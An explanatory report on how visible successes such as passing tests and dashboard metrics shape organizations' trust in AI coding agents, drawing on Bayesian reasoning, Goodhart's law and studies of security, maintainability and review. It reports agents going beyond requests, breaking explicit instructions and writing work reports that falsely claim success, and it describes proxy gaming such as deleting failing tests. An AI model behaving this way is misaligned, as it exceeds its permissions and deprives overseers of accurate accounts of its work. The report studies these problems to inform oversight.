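# How visible successes shape organizational trust in AI agents

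## What can an organization see of an AI agent's work?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) or a browser. Companies that give agents software work judge them largely by visible success, meaning good results that they see in the ordinary course of business, such as a passing test or a shipped feature. Other qualities of the same work are seldom visible. For example, a change can do what the customer wanted but contain a security flaw, and the agent's account of how it made the change can be wrong. A long run of visible success can lead a company to trust its agents on these other qualities too, and that trust may or may not be deserved.

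### One change, from request to production

The payments company Stripe has described in some detail how its own coding agents, which it calls minions, work. InfoQ (2026) reported that by March 2026 they were producing more than 1,300 code changes a week. Human engineers reviewed every change and wrote none of the code.

Stripe's *Minions* describes an agent that starts work when an engineer tags it in a chat thread where colleagues are discussing a change. The agent receives the whole thread and any links in it, then works on a machine with no connection to the internet or to production, the live systems that customers use. Because of that isolation, Stripe lets it run without asking a human for permission at each step. Between the agent's steps, ordinary programs run, including linters, which check code for style errors and common mistakes.

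When the agent uploads its code, it triggers continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests every code change before it joins the shared code. Stripe has more than three million tests and runs a selection of them each time. If some fail and no automatic repair exists, the agent gets the failures back and tries once more. Stripe stops at two rounds because CI takes time and money and further rounds help little. The agent also prepares a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for checks and review before anyone merges it. The engineer who asked for the work looks it over and, if it seems good, asks another engineer to review it.

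So far, the engineer at least can see the request, the changed lines, the test results and a web page showing the agent's decisions and actions. GitHub, the code-hosting company, keeps similar logs for its Copilot agent. Since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), every commit (a saved set of changes) by its cloud agent has carried a link to the log and the name of the person who set the task. Access depends on where the agent ran, though, so two identical changes may leave very different records. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, anyone with access to a repository, the project's store of code, can open the logs of cloud sessions, and nobody can delete them. Sessions on a developer's own machine are private by default, and the developer can delete them.

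The next step is code review, in which someone other than the author reads the changed lines and approves them or objects. This always happens at Stripe, but in public projects it often leaves no record. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, a 2026 analysis of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, found no recorded review for 61.38% of them. More than half of the pull requests with a recorded review were reviewed only by other AI agents. A maintainer can read a change without commenting, so the true share of unread changes is probably lower than 61%.

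After approval, the change goes into production as part of a release, a new version of the software. Monitoring tools record crashes and slow responses, and alert the engineers on call. From then on, managers mostly see the change in the totals on a delivery dashboard, which displays figures for software output and stability. Many teams use the five figures that Harvey describes in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*; DORA is a research programme on software delivery. Three of them measure flow: how long a change takes to reach production, how often the team deploys, and how fast it recovers from a failed deployment. The other two are the share of deployments that need immediate intervention and the share that are unplanned repairs after an incident. A release that opens a security hole counts as a success on all five until somebody notices the hole.

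Owners and administrators have an even more distant view. GitHub's *New Copilot usage metrics impact dashboard* (2026) shows them the number of pull requests merged per user, the speed of merging, lines of code per day, and an "adoption multiplier", which compares engaged users of Copilot with passive ones. If engaged users merge an average of 20 pull requests a month and passive users merge 10, the multiplier is 2. The equivalent dashboard for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reports merged pull requests, the share of suggestions that developers accept, and accepted lines, without subtracting lines that are later deleted. Leaving out deletions could matter a good deal. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code remained in the final commits, though developers had presumably rejected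 some of the rest as soon as they saw it.

An engineer sees one change closely, a manager sees rates across many changes, and an executive sees rates alongside costs. An executive could in principle open any shared session log, but few would have a reason to.

### What usually leaves no record

Security flaws are the clearest example of a problem that an organization's metrics don't show. They usually involve behavior that nobody thought to specify, so no test checks for it. A page for viewing an invoice can pass every test and still show a stranger's invoice to anyone who edits the number in the web address.

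Code maintenance comes months later and often falls to another team. *Who Finishes the Job?*, a 2026 study of repairs to merged agent code, cites a survival analysis by Rahman and Shihab, which found that developers changed agent code less often than human code. When they did change agent code, they were more often correcting it than adapting it to new needs. A company that only counted edits would conclude that agent code lasts better.

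Behavior under rare load or unusual timing is hard to see for a different reason: the conditions have not occurred yet. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an order system that marks orders as active or cancelled. Someone asks for a third status, expired, for orders whose payment timed out. An agent can quickly make that small change throughout the code, but this leaves open what should happen when a successful payment arrives just after the timeout, or when a refund is already under way. These cases may never come up on an ordinary day, but they may come up thousands of times on the busiest day of the year, when payments are running slow.

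A pull request shows which files an agent changed, but not which other files it read, what commands it ran, or what it altered elsewhere. Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 real coding sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. In 10.20% of those episodes, the agent had gone beyond the request, for instance by treating a question as permission to edit code, and in 38.33% it had broken an explicit instruction. The data includes only behavior that a developer noticed and complained about, so it misses any overreach that went unnoticed.

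The last item is whether the agent's own report of its work is true. This is easy to overlook because the report is so visible, and it may be the only account of the work a busy engineer reads. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 such reports with the logs of the sessions behind them. In 162 of the reports, or 37.24%, at least one claim was false or went further than the logs supported. Outright invention was not typical. In two cases, the agent ran real checks that had no bearing on what it claimed. In the first, it merged the changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to a different branch from the one the pull request tracked, so the changes had not reached the pull request. In the second, it reported that production was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined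 the previous version. The sample comes from public projects whose developers had opted in to logging, and Yang and colleagues do not extend the percentage beyond it.

When agents' final reports are false, they seem to overstate success. *AgentSWE*, a 2026 test of whether coding agents can build other agents to order, found nine final reports that the records contradicted, and in all nine the agent claimed to have completed the work. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but it suggests that an agent's admission of failure is more credible than its claim of success.

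All five of these are unobserved dimensions, meaning qualities of the agent's work or conduct that the organization does not routinely check. Which dimensions are unobserved depends on the organization. A company that pays specialists to attack its own software observes security at least partly, while its competitor may not. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares reports with session logs. On their sample, it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. A company that ran it on every report would observe honesty fairly well, but one that stores every log without opening any does not observe honesty at all.

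*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a "selective visibility problem" in which agents produce far more intermediate steps than people can read, so somebody has to choose what to show. Every organization will therefore leave some aspects of an agent's work unobserved, but organizations differ in which aspects they miss and what their people assume about them.

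### Proxies, trust and reliance

When organizations cannot observe something directly, they use a proxy that is easier to measure. They use passed tests as a proxy for correct software and merged pull requests as a proxy for useful work. In its guide to Copilot's usage figures, GitHub lists the question "Do developers trust Copilot's output?" and answers it with the trend in acceptance rates. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, object to equating acceptance with trust. A developer may accept a suggestion because a deadline is near, and many developers use these tools while distrusting their accuracy.

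Here, trust means the belief that an agent will do what is needed in a situation where it could fail. Reliance is what people do because of that trust, such as reviewing less or granting wider permissions. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, the standard treatment of the subject, argues that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely, as most agents are for most of the people who manage them. Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, while trust is held by whoever is judging it, and either can exist without the other.

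Calibrated trust matches how reliable the agent is on the dimension in question. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leaves a useful tool idle. The dimension matters because an agent can merit great confidence in its ability to pass tests and very little in its descriptions of what it did. Baltes and colleagues add a distinction from philosophy between trust that fits the facts and trust that rests on good evidence. A manager who relies on careful performance reports that turn out to be forged had good grounds for trust but was still wrong, while one who guesses the right level of trust is right only by luck. A clean record afterwards therefore does not prove that an organization had good reason for its confidence beforehand.

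Most research on trust concerns one person and one machine. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) treats the organization as a party that trusts in its own right, and shows why this changes the evidence it needs. Suppose an agent writes a small fix for a failing test. If a developer reads the fix before accepting it, it has to be correct, and the developer will probably catch any error. If the agent commits the same fix without review, the organization also needs to know how bad an error could be and how soon anyone would notice.

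Because an organization has no single mind, observers have to infer its confidence in agents from what its people say and from its rules about who must review a change and what an agent may access or modify. Rules are only indirect evidence, since a company may drop a review requirement because it is short of reviewers, even if nobody there trusts the agents more than before.

### Four claims

The worry that visible success breeds misplaced trust bundles together four claims, and evidence for one of them does little to establish the others.

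1. Visible success says little about the qualities that nobody checks.
2. People infer those hidden qualities from visible success anyway.
3. Organizations then check less, or permit agents more.
4. Harm follows.

How far the first claim holds depends on how often the visible and hidden qualities go together, which researchers can measure by inspecting code that has already passed its tests. If the first claim is false, the inference in the second is reasonable. The second claim is about people's beliefs, so researchers can test it with experiments on judgment or surveys of executives and engineers. It could be true even if the third is false, because a chief executive may think too highly of an agent without the company changing its review rules.

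Early figures on the third claim point in different directions. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) tracked public repositories that accept agent-written changes. The share that merged all such changes without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarizes a finding by Zhong and colleagues that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. By contrast, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found less human review in public AI research repositories where there was more evidence of automation. However, the gap between changes with and without detected AI use disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific accounts produce it. None of these figures can show that past success caused a change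 in checking, as the third claim requires.

The fourth claim holds only if there is damage that more checking would have prevented. In 90.50% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, the only consequence for developers was extra effort or lost trust. Only 11 episodes did harm that was hard to reverse, such as publishing a release without confirmation. But in 91.49% of the cases where the logs show how a problem ended, the agent fixed it only after the developer objected. Tang and colleagues conclude that the low damage depends on people watching. Their data don't cover what happens when people watch less, because every episode began with a developer who was paying attention.

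## How much does a visible success say about a quality nobody checks?

A visible success is evidence of a hidden quality only if the agent would have been less likely to succeed without that quality. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much the success should raise confidence in the quality.

### One pass and twenty passes

Take the invoice page that passes every test but can show a customer a stranger's invoice. Let H mean that an agent habitually checks whether a user may see a record before displaying it, and let V mean that its work passes the company's tests. The probability of H after a pass is:

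P(H | V) = P(V | H) × P(H) / [P(V | H) × P(H) + P(V | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the prior, the probability a manager assigns to H before seeing the result. P(V | H) is the chance of a pass if the agent has the habit, and P(V | not H) is the chance of a pass if it doesn't.

Suppose that before testing, the probability that an agent has the habit is 60%. Suppose also that agents with the habit pass 95% of the time and agents without it pass 90% of the time, because hardly any tests try to open another customer's invoice. A pass then raises the probability that the agent has the habit to 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.36), or about 61%.

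The likelihood ratio, P(V | H) / P(V | not H), measures the strength of the evidence. Here it is 95/90, or about 1.06. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a pass, so odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.58 to 1. If the ratio were exactly 1, a pass would not change the odds, however high the pass rate. A manager who knows only that the agent passes 95% of its tests has just one of the ratio's two numbers and can't work out how strong the evidence from a pass is.

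In this example, a failure is more informative than a pass. Agents without the habit fail twice as often (10% against 5%), so one failure halves the odds that the agent has it, and the manager's confidence falls from 60% to 43%. Offsetting that failure would take 13 passes.

Small pieces of evidence add up if they are independent, meaning that for an agent of either kind, the result of one test has no bearing on the next. Twenty independent passes multiply the odds by about 2.9 and raise the manager's estimate to about 82%. But if all twenty tests log in as the invoice's owner, they share one blind spot, and an agent that passes the first will pass the other nineteen whether or not it has the habit. The whole record then provides little more evidence than a single pass, and the manager's estimate should stay near 61%. Most real records probably fall between these two cases.

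Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured shared blind spots among eight AI judges, language models that accept or reject another model's answer. On a set of mathematics problems, a judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. A majority vote over nine such judgments accepted 95.5% of right answers and 53.4% of wrong ones, again a ratio of about 1.8. A third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges, compared with about 15% if the judges had made their mistakes independently.

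More judges helped on a set of difficult science questions, where the majority vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single judge and slightly more right ones. Voting amplifies whatever most of the judges think, so it helps when most of them see the mistake. For the many public pull requests that only other AI agents review, three approvals may therefore be worth about as much as one.

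The value of a pass also depends on which model wrote the code. Iyengar found that among wrong solutions to HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o, a much stronger model though now an old one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that passing solutions were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Both findings can hold because a strong model writes few wrong solutions, so even if more of them pass, they can make up a smaller share of all its passing solutions.

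Suppose a weak agent is right 20% of the time and a strong one 90%, and that right answers always pass. With the two HumanEval rates, a pass raises the probability that the weak agent's answer is right from 20% to 94%, and the strong agent's from 90% to 97%. The strong agent's passing work deserves slightly more confidence, but nearly all of that confidence was justified before the test. As agents improve, a fixed set of tests adds less confidence, and a company relies more on whatever its prior was based on.

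### What "no incidents" means

A company may also cite an absence of failures as evidence. Some surgeons did this in the 1990s, when they reported series of keyhole operations with no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that if an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is more than about 30, the upper 95% bound on its probability is roughly 3/n.

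If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The rule comes from setting this chance to 5% and solving for p, which gives about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.3%, because an agent that failed more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of producing such a record.

This assumes that somebody notices every failure. Vets face the same problem when they try to show that a country's cattle are free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in a review of the statistical methods for showing this, give the chance of detecting at least one case as 1 − (1 − p × Se)^n, where p is the share of animals infected, Se is the chance that the surveillance detects an infected animal, and n is the number of animals tested. The same correction works for an agent with n runs. If people notice only a share d of its failures, the bound becomes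 about 3/(nd). With 1,000 runs and one failure in twenty noticed, the bound rises from 0.3% to 6%. At that rate the agent would have failed about 60 times and the company would have expected to hear of three failures, but there would still be about a 5% chance that it heard of none.

One in twenty is a plausible figure. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of studies that compared reported side effects with those found by closer monitoring, put the median unreported share at 94%. Nobody has a comparable figure for all the ways agents fail. A crash is hard to miss, so d is probably close to 1 for crashes, but it may be close to 0 for false work reports that nobody compares with the logs. The same 1,000 runs can therefore justify a tight bound on one kind of failure and no useful bound on another.

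*Freedom from infection* (Nelli, Surendra and colleagues, 2024) shows that two facilities can both report no malaria yet provide very different evidence that their areas are free of it. The study covered 46 health facilities in two Indonesian districts over three years. One facility with no reported cases consistently tested large numbers of people, and the model put the probability that its area was malaria-free close to 1. Another also reported no cases, but it tested only one or two people a month, out of an average of 337 with fever. The model's estimates for its area varied between 0 and 150 infections per 10,000 people. One of the districts, Magelang, was declared malaria-free in 2014. It then had fewer resources for prevention and did less testing, and within a year it had an outbreak. A company that cuts back review after a good year runs a similar risk, because d falls and a lack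 of reported problems becomes weaker evidence that there are none, although it looks the same on a dashboard.

The length of observation also matters. When a study reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A month without complaints about maintainability is almost no evidence that code is maintainable, because the people who would complain have not yet had to change it.

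The 3/n rule also treats runs as independent, and Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give reasons to doubt this for software. Inputs that trigger failures often arrive close together, and one failure can corrupt a program's internal state and so cause another. In the most extreme case, every run has the same result as the first. A system with a 30% chance of failing on any given run then has a 70% chance of a thousand clean runs in a row, the same as its chance of a single clean run. An agent's changes to an order system might run cleanly through a quiet spring and then fail repeatedly on the busiest day of the year.

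How much the independence assumption matters depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. Salako and Zhao find cases where assuming independence does no harm, and others where an unbroken run of successes should leave an assessor less confident than a run with a few failures in it. This is because a few scattered failures suggest that the trials are independent, while an unbroken run doesn't. In a related paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako warns that ignoring even a slight correlation can, in the worst case, lead to badly misplaced confidence.

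The opposite error is to treat the bound as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and that it is better to use everything already known. An assessor who initially considers every failure rate equally likely would expect a rate of about 0.1%, a third of the bound, after 1,000 clean and fully observed runs. One who knows that similar agents have done well could reasonably expect a lower rate.

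### Why optimizing a proxy weakens it

The discussion so far has assumed that the link between the visible result and the hidden quality stays fixed. In practice, companies select agents, adjust their instructions and reward teams according to the visible result, which tends to weaken the link. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something, an observation now known as Goodhart's law.

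A simple model shows how it works. Let H now be an amount of hidden quality and V a visible score, with V = H + e. The error e is everything that raises or lowers the score without affecting the quality. If H and e are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected quality at a score of v is:

v × var(H) / (var(H) + var(e))

The variance, var, measures how widely a quantity spreads. When both variances are 1, the expected quality is v/2, so an agent that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1. The other half of its score comes from luck or something else unrelated to quality. This matters to a company that tries many agents and keeps the best scorer, because the higher the winning score, the further the agent's quality is expected to fall below it.

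Optimization can also increase var(e). Once scores matter, some teams and agents raise them without improving quality, such as by writing code to fit the particular cases in a test. If var(e) rises from 1 to 3, the expected quality falls from v/2 to v/4, so the expected quality of the agent that scores 2 falls from 1 to 0.5.

In this model, a higher score still predicts higher true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the same formula and points out that this kind of error alone can never make true quality fall as the proxy rises. But its experiments optimized language models against a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, and beyond some point true quality fell while the proxy score kept rising. Independent normal error therefore can't have been the only cause.

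The error in a score may have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than a normal distribution allows. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if the error has a power-law tail heavier than the quality's tail, the two can be negatively correlated among the top scores. The best scores then come mostly from extreme errors. For example, an agent that deletes every failing test reaches a perfect pass rate whatever its code does. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and quality are independent, and shows that as the score rises without limit, expected quality can climb to its maximum, stall below it, or sink to its minimum. The severity of Goodhart's law therefore depends on the errors, and some scores remain useful even under heavy optimization.

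*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the simple noise effect as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to deal with, since Bayes' rule corrects for it. A manager who knows the two variances can discount the score. A sharp change in behavior at extreme scores is much harder to anticipate, because data from ordinary scores shows little sign of it.

Letting an agent retry until its tests pass is a mild and very common form of optimization. If each attempt at a change has a 60% chance of being secure, and secure and insecure attempts pass the tests 95% and 90% of the time, as before, then 93% of first attempts pass. Allowing one fresh attempt after a failure raises the share of changes that eventually pass to 99.5%, but only 61% of the passing changes are secure, the same share as without the retry. Stroebl and colleagues show that even unlimited retries cannot raise accuracy above this kind of ceiling.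 Tasks that need many attempts also tend to be hard, and false passes are more common on hard tasks. When they included a penalty for each wrong solution that got through, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. Real agents usually see the error messages before trying again, so their second attempts may be better than fresh ones, but the messages concern only what the tests cover.

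### The case for the inference

The invoice example assumed that tests barely measure the hidden quality, which may be too pessimistic. A visible success can be good evidence of a quality that nobody tests if both come from the same general skill. A programmer who writes correct code under pressure probably writes safer code than one who can't, and the same may be true of agents.

Language models differ in something like general skill. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits behind many scores, to the results of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. As *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, the method separates what tests have in common from what is specific to each, so a large common factor means that a good score on one test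 predicts good scores on the others, and probably on a similar test that nobody has run. But all ten benchmarks measure what a model can do, and honest reporting or respect for permissions depends on what it chooses to do. The result also concerns differences between models, so it is more useful to a company choosing an agent than to a reviewer deciding which of that agent's changes to trust.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the qualities at issue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, two sets of tasks: general assistant work, and customer service tasks such as issuing refunds and changing bookings. Each model did each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose, and used an AI judge to look for broken rules, such as changing a booking without authorization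 or skipping an identity check.

Some hidden qualities improved along with visible ability. The most capable model from each provider broke the fewest rules, and more capable models generally coped better with disruption and judged their own chances of success more accurately. But smaller models were often at least as consistent from one run to the next as larger ones, and overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of large gains in accuracy. On this evidence, a company could reasonably expect a more accurate agent to break fewer rules, but it should not assume that an agent that completes a task once will do so again.

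Stroebl and colleagues found some supporting evidence in code. Among solutions that passed the basic HumanEval tests, the incorrect ones were harder to read than the correct ones, for every model and by every measure they used, including naming and comments. Correctness and readability seem to go together, at least in short exercises, so good evidence of one is some evidence of the other.

A test can also exercise a hidden quality without anyone intending it to. If an agent keeps adding features to code that it wrote a year ago, and they keep working, the old code was probably not too badly organized. Tests that happen to log in as one customer and request another's records will catch the invoice flaw. Suppose such tests cut the pass rate of agents without the habit from 90% to 50%. The likelihood ratio is then 1.9, and a single pass raises the manager's confidence from 60% to 74%. Five independent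 passes raise it to 97%, much higher than twenty passes did before.

### When a good record justifies wider trust

A record of visible success supports trust in an unchecked quality to the extent that it meets five conditions.

1. Without the quality, success would have been clearly less likely. Either the work itself exercises the quality, or someone has measured how often the two go together in work of this kind.
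2. The successes come from varied tasks, and from checks that don't all miss the same things.
3. Somebody would probably have noticed a failure, and enough time has passed for one to show.
4. Someone has confirmed the link between the visible measure and the quality since people began trying to raise the measure.
5. The work ahead resembles the work behind, with the same model, similar tasks and similar permissions. Iyengar's results suggest measuring a check's error rates again whenever the model changes, since the same tests let through very different shares of wrong code from different models.

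Suppose an agent has spent a year updating third-party software libraries across forty of a company's products, and security specialists have attacked a random sample of those updates and found almost no flaws. The company has good reason to trust the security of the next update, even if nobody inspects it. It has much less reason to let the agent redesign the login system, and almost no reason to believe the agent's reports of what it did, because the specialists never examined those reports.

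The first condition is usually the hardest to assess. Dashboards show pass rates, but not P(V | not H), the share of bad work that passes. A company can estimate that share only by finding bad work among the changes it has already accepted.

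## How often does code that passes its tests fall short in other ways?

Several research groups have taken code that passes its tests and checked it for qualities the tests don't cover, such as security or ease of maintenance. They often find a large shortfall, but its size depends heavily on how they chose the tasks, and only some of the groups checked human-written code in the same way.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

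In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared automated test results with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. The tests came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from Python projects where a fix counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. Four maintainers from three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests by five models as if deciding whether to merge them. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

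The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and would have accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers' decisions are evidently noisy, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches they would merge 34% of the time scores 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was still about 24 percentage points below the automated score on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The tests rarely rejected valid patches. The 31 patches that failed covered 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those problems.

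The mildest reason for rejection was poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Some patches broke something elsewhere in the project, and the worst did not fix the original problem, even though they passed the tests for it. These reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't fix the problem. Claude Opus 4 produced more patches whose only fault was code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

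METR does not conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt per task and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after the first review. The human patches had already been through that process, so the study compares the agents' first drafts with finished human work. Nobody knows how many human first drafts the same maintainers would have accepted. The maintainers also had no CI results, and they may have recognized some of the old human patches. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents.

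METR's smaller study from August 2025 suggests why passing tests may be such weak evidence of quality. Its staff reviewed 15 changes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made to two projects with high standards. None was ready to merge, though four had passed all of the original developers' tests. METR estimated that those four needed an average of 26 minutes of further work, on tasks that had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. Three of the four had formatting or similar errors, as did 73% of the changes that had failed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, as did 91% of the changes that had failed. The likelihood ratio of a pass was therefore close to 1 for these qualities, although four passing changes are far too few to measure it.

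The newest model in the March study came out in September 2025, so the 24-point gap is for models that are now more than a year old. Both scores rose across the five models. The automated score rose about 10 points a year faster than maintainer acceptance, but that difference was barely significant and became much smaller when METR included only the models that had been the best of their time, so it is unclear whether the gap was widening. The evidence on 2026 models is mostly anecdotal. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a blog post, describes a recent model that repeated the same expression instead of naming it and left unexplained numbers in the code. The same model produced a good design for a hard problem when the author told it to look closely, which fits METR's view that better instructions could remove many of these faults.

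### Security

Maintainers accept or reject changes partly on taste. Security is easier to score because a test can try to exploit a flaw. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests for real Python projects. For each task, they found a past change that had fixed a security hole, went back to the version before the fix, and removed the faulty feature. They then had an agent write a request that described what the feature should do but not the security risk. One set of tests checks whether the new code works, and another, based on the tests that came with the original fix, checks whether the hole is back.

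Of the 12 combinations, Claude 4 Sonnet running in SWE-Agent, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands, produced working code most often. It solved 57.0% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of the tasks got a solution that was both working and secure, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. One of them was a password check for Django, a popular web framework. The secure version does some dummy work when an account has no usable password, so that every reply takes about the same time. The agent's version replied immediately in that case, so an attacker could use the difference in timing to work out which usernames exist. Naming the type of flaw in advance raised the share of tasks with a working and secure solution only to 15.1%, and slightly fewer solutions worked.

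Zhao and colleagues deliberately limited SusVibes to features that a human developer had once written insecurely and whose flaws the project's functional tests had missed, so these figures are not estimates for ordinary code. The developers' original versions would all score zero on security. The results show that agents often leave security flaws where people have left them before and ordinary tests miss them, but they can't show that agents write less secure code than people.

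Many of the figures in circulation come from Endor Labs, which sells security tools and runs an extended version of SusVibes with 200 tasks. *Tests Pass, Code Is Vulnerable* (2026), a page by another vendor, Hyrax, gives the best result in June 2026 as 84.9% functional and 24.0% secure. The leaderboard in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* confirms both numbers, for the coding tool Cursor with the model GPT-5.5. But Hyrax wrongly says that the agent is given vulnerable code and told to fix it. The agent is actually asked to add a feature and given general advice to follow good security practice, with no mention of a vulnerability. This difference matters because an agent told to fix a vulnerability would fail its visible task by leaving it open, while an agent in SusVibes can complete the visible task and still leave a vulnerability that nobody asked about.

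By September, newer models had done considerably better, Haynes (2026) reported for Endor Labs in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. The table shows some of the company's results, with the share of working solutions that were also secure in the last column.

| Agent software and model | Tested in 2026 | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
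|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

In the spring, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 produced working code at about the same rate in Cursor, but one was more than twice as likely to write a secure solution. Across all 21 combinations on the June leaderboard, the correlation between the scores for working code and secure code is about 0.7, partly because a solution has to work before it can count as secure. Among the 14 combinations that solved more than 60% of the tasks, the correlation is close to zero. A company could have used the working-code scores to rule out weak agents, but not to predict which of the strong ones wrote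 more secure code.

Newer models score better on both measures, but 89 of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions still contained the flaw, and finding the 67 secure ones would mean reviewing all 156. Haynes concludes that passing tests "tells you nothing about security", which is a stronger claim than the data support. The benchmark doesn't record how often solutions that fail the functional tests would have been secure, so nobody can calculate how much a pass should raise or lower a reviewer's confidence that the code is secure.

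A company may also change the security of its code by switching agent software, even if it keeps the same model. When Endor Labs first tested Claude Fable 5, in Claude Code, 19% of its solutions were secure. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reported 29% for the same model in Cursor.

Agents look better in ordinary work. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the same 33,596 agent-written pull requests in which other researchers had found few recorded reviews with 4,027 human ones from projects that also used agents. A program that searched the new code for suspicious patterns, such as hardcoded passwords, found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, though its changes were also far larger, with a median of 495 lines compared with 52 for people.

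A pattern search can find a password written in the code, but it would miss both the Django timing flaw and the invoice page that shows a stranger's invoice, because the fault in each is something the code fails to do. The pull requests also date from before August 2025, and people may have given agents the easier jobs. Still, Kraishan's comparison has a human baseline, which SusVibes lacks, and agents did no worse than people on the obvious kinds of mistake.

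### Building on the code later

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how easy code is to maintain by having an agent change it. They used 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. They removed the code inside some of a project's functions, leaving the names and inputs, and asked an agent to write the missing code. They kept the result only if it passed the project's existing tests. This gave them two working versions of the project, one with the original human code and one with the agent's. The same agent then attempted the same follow-up task on each version, and the tests for that task determined whether it had succeeded.

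The four models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. In 12 of the 16 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the agent succeeded less often when it built on agent code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark of longer changes to professional software. In the other four pairings, the agent did as well or better with agent code, but two of those results came from only 16 tasks. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, an abstract from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes the same design and models. It reports drops of 1.0 to 13.0 points and calls the effect consistent, which overstates the agreement among the 16 pairings.

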